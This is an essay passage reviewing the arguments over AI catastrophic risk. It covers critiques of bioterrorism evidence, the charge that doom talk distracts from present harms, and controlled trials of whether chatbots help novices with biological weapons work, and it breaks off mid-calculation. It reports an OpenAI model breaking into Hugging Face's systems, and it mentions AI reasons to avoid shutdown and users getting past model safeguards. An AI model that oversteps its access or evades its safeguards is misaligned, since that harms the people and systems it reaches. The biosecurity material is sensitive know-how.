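*Propaganda or Science*, which the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2023, is a more thorough attack. It criticizes the use of the scenario to argue against open models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and alter. Users can remove such a model's safeguards, and nobody can recall it. 1a3orn proposed two tests for any claim that open models would help bioterrorists. First, the model must provide information that people could not easily get elsewhere. Banning a chatbot because it can explain gunpowder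 makes no sense if an encyclopedia explains it too. Second, the lack of that information must be a large part of what stops would-be bioterrorists.

1a3orn then followed every citation on biological risk in "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models", a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some led to background material on other subjects, and others to Anthropic's conclusions, which were based on data that nobody outside the company could see. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* was explicitly speculative. The only experiment the citations led to was the MIT exercise. Hendrycks and colleagues had also cited that exercise to support the claim that chatbots can give step-by-step instructions for making deadly pathogens, which went further than anything Soice and colleagues had shown. A follow-up study by some of the same researchers, using an open model without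 its safeguards, again had no comparison group restricted to a search engine.

The post's citation-checking is hard to fault. The post also made a harsher charge against Open Philanthropy, the charity that had funded most of the organisations in the chain. 1a3orn suspected that the charity had paid for footnotes to support a ban it already wanted.

People who knew the field replied in the comments, several of which are still on the LessWrong page for *Propaganda or Science*. One of the policy paper's co-authors agreed that the criticism of the biological evidence was valid. Another commenter pointed to a footnote stating that the paper did not claim existing models were too dangerous to release. 1a3orn conceded paying too little attention to the difference between present and future models, but objected that the paper's recommendations were for the present. One of the follow-up study's authors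 also acknowledged that some criticisms were justified.

The charge about money was weaker. One commenter, who worked for another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, could recall only one project that the funder had requested, a set of case studies on standards. The commenter also noted that Open Philanthropy had funded the institute behind a paper 1a3orn approved of, which argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making biological weapons. This is evidence against the claim that Open Philanthropy bought conclusions, though shared funding can still influence which questions researchers ask.

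The hardest reply to answer came from an employee of SecureBio, where some of the MIT authors worked. The employee argued that biosecurity researchers often hold evidence they think is too dangerous to publish, so outsiders who judge them only by their papers will underestimate their case. The employee admitted that when someone misreads a secret example, nobody can point out the mistake. 1a3orn answered that an organisation that uses secret information to argue for laws must be "above reproach" in everything it does show, and should pay critics it trusts to examine the rest.

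That seems right, and it applies to Anthropic's private briefings as much as to SecureBio. But some of the missing evidence did not need to be secret, because researchers could give one group a chatbot and another a search engine, then publish the scores without the answers. A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a version of the post on another forum, mentioned that RAND and Gryphon Scientific were already writing up such a comparison.

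## The charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

The suspicion that a rich charity had paid for alarming footnotes about biological weapons was part of a broader complaint. Since early 2023, many researchers and journalists have argued that talk of catastrophe draws effort away from helping the people AI already harms, and that this suits the companies responsible. Most of these critics attack the idea that loss of control could lead to extinction and say much less about pandemics.

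### The critics' case

The organisers of the pause letter cited in its support "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), the paper that led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Four of the researchers who wrote the paper replied to the letter within days. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said the letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

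Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In their view, the signatories worried about imaginary digital minds while companies were exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. Gebru and colleagues blamed this focus on longtermism, an ethical outlook that gives great weight to people in the distant future. They also argued that talk of powerful minds leads people to hold the machine responsible for what its builders did. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and holding them responsible for what their products generate.

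Their complaint that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" is too strong. The letter did not mention the workers, but it discussed machine-made propaganda, and the watermarks they praised are a remedy for synthetic media, one of the harms on their list.

After Hinton left Google, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, also warned against "sci-fi" dressed up as science. In June, *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. According to Swoboda and colleagues, *Nature* objected that the doomsday story encourages countries to race each other, which brings in investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also objected that the story lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

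Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended the case in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that "boosters", who promise that AI will save the world, and "doomers", who fear that AI will end it, believe the same hype, because both assume that companies are building something immensely powerful. Bender and Hanna think the companies are selling heavily promoted text generators. That view has become harder to defend now that models complete software tasks that take skilled people more than a day.

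### Two harms, with cases

Gebru and colleagues mention workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems. Time had documented a case in January 2023, two months before the pause letter. OpenAI had hired a contractor, Sama, whose employees in Kenya took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour for reading and labelling descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI used their labels to train a filter that would keep such material away from ChatGPT's users. All four workers whom Time interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally.

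Synthetic media was second on the critics' list. In September 2023, schoolchildren in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, used an AI app to make fake nudes from ordinary photographs of more than 20 local girls, the youngest aged 11, and shared the fakes on WhatsApp. In July 2024, a juvenile court sentenced 15 of the children responsible to a year's probation.

Journalists around the world reported both cases. Any neglect of these harms was mostly in how politicians, companies and donors responded.

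The charge of distraction covers four claims, any one of which could be true while the others are false. Talk of catastrophe might draw public attention away from present harms, take money and talent from work on them, focus the law on hypothetical systems, or serve AI companies by advertising their power and shaping the rules.

### Public attention

Talk of catastrophe would take attention from present harms only if people had a more or less fixed amount of attention for AI. A story about extinction would then displace one about Kenyan workers rather than one unrelated to AI. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that human attention is finite and that people copy each other in deciding what to attend to. Both points are true, but they don't show which stories would get less attention. A frightening story could also make readers more curious about AI in general, including its present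 harms.

Erich Grunewald, whose work Swoboda and colleagues cite, checked this in late 2023 by comparing Google searches before, during and after that spring's burst of coverage of extinction risk. Searches for most of the critics and their organisations held steady or rose. Grunewald also used a statistical model to separate the effect of extinction talk from that of growing interest in AI. Most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The clearest negative effect was on searches for copyright, although these still rose overall.

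The search data are weak evidence, as Grunewald admitted, because many other things could have affected them. Some people presumably looked up Gebru or Bender because of the argument about extinction, rather than to read about labour conditions. But the critics had offered hardly any measurements.

### Money and talent

The critics can point to a real imbalance in funding. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile review of that year's "AI panic", estimates that organisations linked to effective altruism had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. The estimate excludes grants for work on fairness, privacy or jobs. By comparison, in August 2023 the Ford Foundation granted a total of about $2.4 million over two to three years to organisations led by two of the best-known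 critics, Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute.

Later estimates are higher and less careful. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, puts the funding at perhaps a billion dollars, without a breakdown. In a 2026 report, the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, said that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, had already spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's account of that report deceptive. Coefficient Giving also funds malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, among other causes, so its total giving is a poor measure of its spending on AI. Even the report's smaller figure, $611 million, covers political candidates and "dark money" groups,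 which don't disclose their donors, as well as AI safety groups.

Counting only organisations' grants can also make the total too low. Politico reported in 2024 that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had given the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. That was more than Techdirt's estimate for the whole field.

None of these totals shows that work on present harms lost money, which would be true only if the donors would otherwise have funded that work. Techdirt quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that half a billion dollars could have saved 100,000 lives, at $5,000 each. Pinker was thinking of malaria. Poor people at risk of disease may well have lost more from this shift in philanthropy than researchers on algorithmic bias did, since these donors had never funded such researchers on a similar scale. In November 2023, ten American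 foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's present harms.

The claim about talent has the same problem. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports a complaint that the safety side is better organised and better at recruiting students. A student who joins a safety group at Stanford might otherwise have studied bias in hiring software, but might also have joined a bank or an AI company.

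### Law, and the fellows in Washington

Talk of catastrophe drew lawmaking away from present harms only if legislators wrote rules for future systems in place of protections they would otherwise have passed. The best-known reporting on this is Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which Politico published in October 2023. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think-tanks. The fellows were already involved in negotiations over AI regulation, and had close ties to a network that wanted Washington to focus on long-term risks.

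Fortune (2023) described this influence as covert, which seems exaggerated. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows, openly presented itself as a remedy for the government's lack of technical expertise. Its fellows served for one or two years, and most had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. But the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million. This created a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had also been an early backer of OpenAI, a company that any AI law would affect.

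A dozen well-placed advisers could matter a great deal in offices where hardly anyone understands the technology. Their presence shows that they had an opportunity to influence the law. To show that they distracted from present harms, critics would also have to find a protection that failed because of them, such as a privacy bill that stalled while staff worked on extinction risk.

The laws are mostly evidence against the charge. President Biden's executive order, signed the same month, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and also set rules for the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues add that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes of the kind made in Almendralejo.

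The Bletchley Park summit fits the critics' account better. Three of its four round tables on risk concerned dangers related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The British organisers said that countries could handle present harms at home or through existing international talks. That approach is reasonable for a two-day meeting, but it does little for people whose governments are doing nothing about those harms.

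Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, now says he was wrong. He changed his mind before survey experiments in Zurich found no such effect on readers. He thinks the argument also fails for campaigns that influence policy, because the safety and ethics camps have repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts since the 2023 executive order, despite being unwilling to cooperate.

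If legislators do neglect present harms, political spending by the tech industry is another, more direct explanation. The left-wing news site Common Dreams reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, has raised $140 million to influence the 2026 midterm elections, with backing from executives at OpenAI, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### What the companies gain

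Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Bristow and colleagues list ways such criticism could help an AI company. A warning of extinction makes a product sound powerful, which may attract investors and recruits. It makes the company's experts seem indispensable to frightened politicians. It can also lead to licensing rules that rivals cannot afford to meet, or keep regulators occupied with future machines while copyright and surveillance go unexamined. News organisations gain too, because alarming stories attract readers.

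These benefits are plausible, but the distraction argument works only if the warnings help the companies more than they harm them. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they do. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear. They point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. OpenAI seems to have done some of this too. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that the company's employment agreements discouraged staff from reporting safety risks.

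The evidence about lobbying over regulation is more damaging to the companies. In June 2023, while Sam Altman was touring the world to call for regulation, Time published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before. It wanted to keep the EU's AI Act from treating its general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category that brings strict legal duties. OpenAI was behaving much as the critics describe when it called for licensing of future models while resisting duties on present ones. However, it made its case in Brussels with ordinary arguments about how its products worked, without needing to invoke extinction.

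Critics who treat all talk of extinction as good for the industry also conflate warnings that support different rules. Licensing might suit OpenAI, but Yudkowsky's worldwide moratorium would destroy most of its business.

### Whether motive bears on truth

*Nature*'s editors questioned motives as well as priorities, comparing talk of doomsday to "a magician's sleight of hand". In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) replied that people assessing dangers should ignore attacks on the messengers' character unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

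That exception is important because people often have to take an insider's word for things they cannot check. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and hears a warning from an executive who would give it 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. The warning should raise the estimate to about 31%. If warnings are so good for business that the executive would give one 80% of the time either way, the listener learns nothing from it, and the estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall.

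People can judge an argument, unlike testimony, without trusting the person who makes it. J. Dmitri Gallow, for example, found weaknesses in the claim that most goals would give an AI reason to avoid shutdown, and he did so without referring to anyone's financial interests. Bengio, a university professor, and Hinton, who had left Google, also had much less to gain from selling AI than Altman did.

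A related objection questions whether industry leaders believe their own warnings. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if those who signed the extinction statement thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut their data centres at once. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) suggests they might believe this and carry on because they think somebody will build such systems anyway, and it had better be conscientious people like themselves. That reasoning is very convenient for them, but they may still sincerely believe it.

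The motives of those who answer the distraction argument deserve the same scrutiny. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Price used to be academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, and Grunewald works in AI governance. On the other side, Nick Clegg was a senior executive at Meta when he said that speculative predictions should not crowd out nearer problems. These affiliations alone don't justify dismissing anyone's arguments, though it is sensible to check their figures.

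### Whether the two concerns compete

Price first answered *Nature* in July 2023 in *Nature and the Machines*, written with the historian Matthew Connelly. They thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, and added that the two kinds of risk are connected. If addictive algorithms are damaging people's mental health, for example, society will be worse at dealing with every other threat.

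Their second reply is about the burden of proof. Price's slogan for it is "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Managers overruled engineers who warned that the cold would stop the seals working, and seven people died. Price suggests that the acceptable risk for a danger to the whole species should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about 1 in 10 million.

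By this standard, the risk from AI easily deserves attention. If the true chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment were only a thousandth of the 10% that many AI researchers gave, it would still be a thousand times Price's limit. Price acknowledges that a low enough bar would let anyone stop anything by describing a terrible enough outcome, but he answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Those probabilities are guesses, however, and the principle doesn't determine how much attention a risk deserves once it has passed the bar, so a government could accept Price's whole argument and still spend too little on present harms such as fraud.

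A more practical reply is that many safeguards help with both kinds of harm. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Time, August 2023) that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to be accountable for what their systems produce, and the pause letter's signatories called for liability and audits. Bristow and colleagues find that both camps doubt the companies' commitment to responsibility, blame competition for much of the danger, and worry that today's design mistakes will be hard to reverse.

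The overlap has limits. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing prejudice and abuse from training data, which would help with discrimination but might do nothing about a system that seeks power. An inspector who spends a month on one job cannot spend it on the other, so the two camps have to set priorities. Their priorities differ largely because they disagree about the risk itself, and measuring attention cannot settle that disagreement. Bristow and colleagues identify the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the sources of the dispute. Work on the problem will seem a distraction to someone who puts that likelihood near zero, and neglected to someone who puts it at 10%.

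### The versions of September 2026

Critics published a new round of essays after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Most of these critics no longer claim that the warnings are insincere. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) thinks Coxon was truly worried, but he cites the policy researcher Jack Stilgoe's point that such claims may create a smokescreen for present dangers whether or not anyone intends it.

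In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept, 2026), Lennard adds AI weapons and data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, to the list of neglected harms. Many Americans have come to resent data centres for their pollution and their presence, and Lennard finds it suspicious that executives warned of extinction just as opposition was growing across party lines. The timing has a simpler explanation, since Coxon's resignation started the public argument and Coxon had nothing to gain from protecting data centres. Fear of extinction and opposition to data centres have also led some people to support the same policy. According to the LPE Project, a group of left-leaning legal scholars, Yudkowsky supports a moratorium on building data centres, as do Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The group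 regrets this because it thinks such politicians have absorbed the industry's belief that AI is about to transform everything.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argued earlier in 2026 that years of exaggerated warnings had helped convince the American government that it must have AI, reliable or not. *Nature*'s editorial had predicted something similar in 2023. In Marcus's main example, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or for drones that act without human approval, and OpenAI then signed a contract instead. He says hype was only "perhaps in part" the cause, which is fair, since armed forces wanted AI long before ChatGPT. The example also counts against the charge of distraction, because the executive who resisted this present misuse, Dario Amodei, is one of the most prominent people warning of catastrophe.

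Gebru's 2023 list already included concentrated power. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the fear of extinction an "ideological distraction" from companies' surveillance of their users and their control of computing power. Marcus goes further in his September essay, arguing that a decade of such warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful. Ball describes a subtler kind of power in his Prospect essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate by persuading journalists that the people who build AI must know best what it will do, and he quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". This criticism is a good one even if the danger is real. Ball noticed that when the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, few reporters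 asked how he had arrived at the number.

Ball also objects to reports that an OpenAI model had "gone rogue" when it broke into Hugging Face's systems. He quotes Melanie Mitchell as saying that "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place." Gebru and colleagues had made the same point about blame three years earlier. In this case, a regulator punishing negligence and a researcher worried about loss of control would both ask for better containment.

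The essays also claim that warnings attract investment. Marcus writes that investors "toss in billions more" every time somebody predicts that AI will kill everyone. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering selling shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and that a machine able to end civilisation can surely handle routine office work such as email. Yet the themes Serazio found in more than seventy television advertisements for AI included efficiency and helping people start businesses, which suggests that companies prefer to sell AI as useful when they pay for the publicity.

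The events of that September also fit poorly with the claim about investment. Lennard concedes that AI shares fell in the days after the warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the AI companies as "in full panic" over public dislike of their products, and afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the midterm elections. A few days of share prices are a poor guide to what investors will do over several years, and warnings that lose a company votes in Congress might still help it raise money. But Marcus offers no comparison that would separate the effect of the warnings from that of the products, which were improving quickly over the same years and gave investors a separate reason to invest.

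## Tests of whether AI helps people make biological weapons, 2024 to August 2026

The 2023 classroom exercise had no comparison group. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation and OpenAI both published studies that had one. Other researchers have since run longer and more realistic trials.

AI models now outscore expert virologists on written tests of laboratory problem-solving. Yet in the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners who had AI models completed the work no more often than beginners who had only the internet. Both results can be right, because a model can do well on a written test without making beginners more likely to complete laboratory work.

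### What each kind of test can show

In a knowledge test, researchers put questions to the model and compare its score with that of experts. No beginners take part. In a planning exercise, people write a plan for an attack and judges mark it, but nobody does any laboratory work. The exercise becomes a controlled uplift trial when researchers add a group that works without AI, ideally with people assigned to the groups at random. In a laboratory trial, beginners use real equipment to carry out a safer substitute for the dangerous work, and researchers count how many finish.

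None of these tests measures how likely an attack is. People rely on expert forecasts for that, but forecasters have no past cases to work from because no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic.

### The first comparisons

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported the results of RAND's planning exercise, in which 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and chatbots played the attackers. They worked in teams of three, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. They spent up to 80 hours on a plan, which judges scored for feasibility on a nine-point scale. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells professional certificates, the teams with a model scored on average 0.22 points lower than the others. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

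Forty-five people in teams of three produce only about 15 plans, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The plans also seem to have been poor. Teams without AI averaged 3.5 out of 9, which counts as "problematic" on the judges' scale (Righetti 2025, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*).

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift". Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly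 have produced it. If the pattern was real, it is odd that experts gained more, because the worry is about beginners. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* adds that the company found dangerous biological information "relatively easy" to get online without AI.

By December 2024, Peppin and colleagues had only four studies of chatbots to compare: the two above, the MIT exercise, and Anthropic's test of its Claude 3 model. Anthropic had found "minor uplift" but had not published the number of participants. Three of the four studies involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk.

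That was a fair description of the evidence, but a small trial that finds no significant effect does not show that there is none. Peppin and colleagues noted that RAND's researchers had presented their findings as exploratory and had not ruled out that later models would be more useful. They also pointed out that nobody had studied whether better access to information helps with the later stages of an attack, such as laboratory work.

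### Models overtake the experts on paper

Test results changed quickly in 2025. That April, researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and elsewhere published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question comes with four to ten statements, and a correct answer must identify every true one and no others. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look up anything, but could not ask AI or a colleague.

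Experts got about 22% of the questions right. The marking gave no credit for nearly right answers, so this score doesn't show how often virologists' experiments fail. Somebody guessing at random would get a question with four statements right about one time in 16, and a question with ten statements right about one time in 1,000. The best AI model outperformed 94% of the virologists, even on questions chosen to match each virologist's speciality.

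Models have improved since. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, reports that a model called Beam scored 52% on the part of the test without images, compared with 21.1% for experts. Beam only tied for third among 13 models, with a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download. Models that can pass such tests therefore no longer come only from companies that can monitor their users.

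The leading companies tightened their rules in response to this kind of evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, with stricter security and stronger filters against help with biological weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, one reason was that Anthropic's own trials had found that AI notably improved novices' plans for acquiring such weapons. In one trial, people with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues warn that some earlier studies of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

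OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In July it rated a new product, ChatGPT Agent, "High" for biological capability under its Preparedness Framework, a rating that required strong safeguards before release.

Both companies described these ratings as precautions, not as findings that the models could help terrorists. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed its danger threshold but could no longer rule it out, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its product could help a novice cause severe harm. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 said several developers had added safeguards because of this uncertainty. It also said it was hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still held attackers back.

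### Beginners at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, mainly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, measured how much AI helps beginners solve eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered most of the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who could program, did longer tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

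AI greatly improved beginners' scores on most tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, slightly ahead of experts. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts scored 31.0%. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and beginners with AI scored 25.3%. The only set of tasks where AI made no clear difference was a virology problem for which everyone had received the key scientific paper. AI may have helped on the other tasks mainly by finding the right information.

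Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which is a little misleading because the figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. This is still a large effect, though much of it depends on ten people, and some participants had experience of testing language models.

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" misuse, because 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. That conclusion is too strong, because participants who didn't mention difficulty had not necessarily got past any safeguards. At least one of the main tests excludes explicitly hazardous questions, so the participants' questions may often not have triggered a refusal.

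Some of the models scored higher alone than beginners did using them. On the molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of the beginners using it. The beginners also trusted their answers too much, which in a laboratory might waste a week of work. When people with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time.

### Beginners in a laboratory

The research group Active Site ran the most informative trial, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience worked for eight weeks in 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use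 the internet alone. The companies' safety filters were off, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The participants had five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were told what result to aim for but not how to achieve it. Nobody could help them, and they had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. Three of the tasks formed the core of the process, and the main measure was how many participants completed all three.

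| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main question, the group with AI did very slightly worse, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Growing cells was the only task where AI had a fairly clear benefit. Participants with AI succeeded at it about six days sooner, and among those who attended regularly, the difference in success rates was statistically significant.

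A result of four against five is also compatible with AI having substantially helped or hindered participants. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

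After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues decided to combine all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also split the tasks other than the warm-up into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group got that far. AI therefore probably helped somewhat, but a very large effect is unlikely.

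The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not need to obtain materials secretly, and did the tasks as separate exercises, some of them simplified, which they never had to join into one project. But a real attacker could study at home, ask other people for help and take longer than eight weeks. One of the trial's two named funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and both funders had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues had registered their main question in advance, which limits how far anyone could have adjusted the analysis to suit a funder.

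### Why strong test scores and weak laboratory results can both be true

In a test question, an expert has already described the experiment in the correct terms and included the details that matter. A beginner in a laboratory may see only that something looks wrong. They have to notice the problem, work out which facts are relevant, put them into a question and then judge the answer. Even a model that gets 52% on the virology test answers nearly half of its questions wrong, and beginners usually can't tell which answers are wrong.

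Some laboratory skills are also easier to pick up by watching. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think AI was less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Counting how many people finish a long project can also hide most of a real benefit from AI at each step. Suppose a project has five steps, and a beginner has a 50% chance of getting through each one. About 3% of beginners will finish. If AI raises the chance at every step to 60%, about 8% will finish. The success rate has more than doubled, but in a trial with 75 people in each group, that would mean about six successes against two, which could easily be luck. This may partly explain what happened at Active Site.

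In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and RAND offered another explanation, that the AI models had often been wrong (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They went back to the AI group's chat records and laboratory notebooks for one task, which began with choosing the right materials from a list. The original analysis had suggested that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. Since only 12 of them completed the task, clumsy laboratory work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested several extra items, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 people ended up using the right materials, and only 29 of those also used the right method.

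The success rate among people who had a workable plan was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, where the original count would imply 12 out of 56, or 21%. Even with a workable plan, 17 people failed. The distinction matters because better AI can correct bad advice more easily than it can give someone laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The 41% rate probably overstates how well the others would have done with good advice, since people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in the laboratory.

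SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) have also challenged the idea that inexperience is much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, but more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. If beginners can learn such skills from videos, however, safeguards on AI alone will not restore the barrier, because AI did not remove it.

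### From a test score to a number of deaths

Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has made the most explicit attempt to use test results to estimate risk. The estimate covers one scenario, in which a single attacker or a very small group makes a virus and causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. It excludes governments, larger terrorist organisations and weapons that don't spread from person to person.

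The calculation estimates how many people could make a suitable virus without being caught, how many of them would try in a given year, how often an attempt would become an epidemic, and how many people would then die. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people (range 23,000 to 405,000) have the ability today, roughly three times the 30,000 that Peppin and colleagues had cited. Because hardly any of them would want to make such a virus, the estimated chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year, or about one every 670 years.

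Righetti then supposes that AI passes two thresholds. In a controlled trial, it enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a flu virus within three months. It also helps them write attack plans that judges score 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale, twice what the teams without AI scored. The number of capable people then rises elevenfold, to about 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, to 1.0%. The chance rises less than the number of capable people because Righetti thinks most of the newcomers would be less likely than trained biologists to attempt an attack.

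In this scenario, expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, an increase of 12,000. An expected death toll is an average over many possible years, in nearly all of which nobody dies. Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability gives the size of the epidemic that the headline figures imply:

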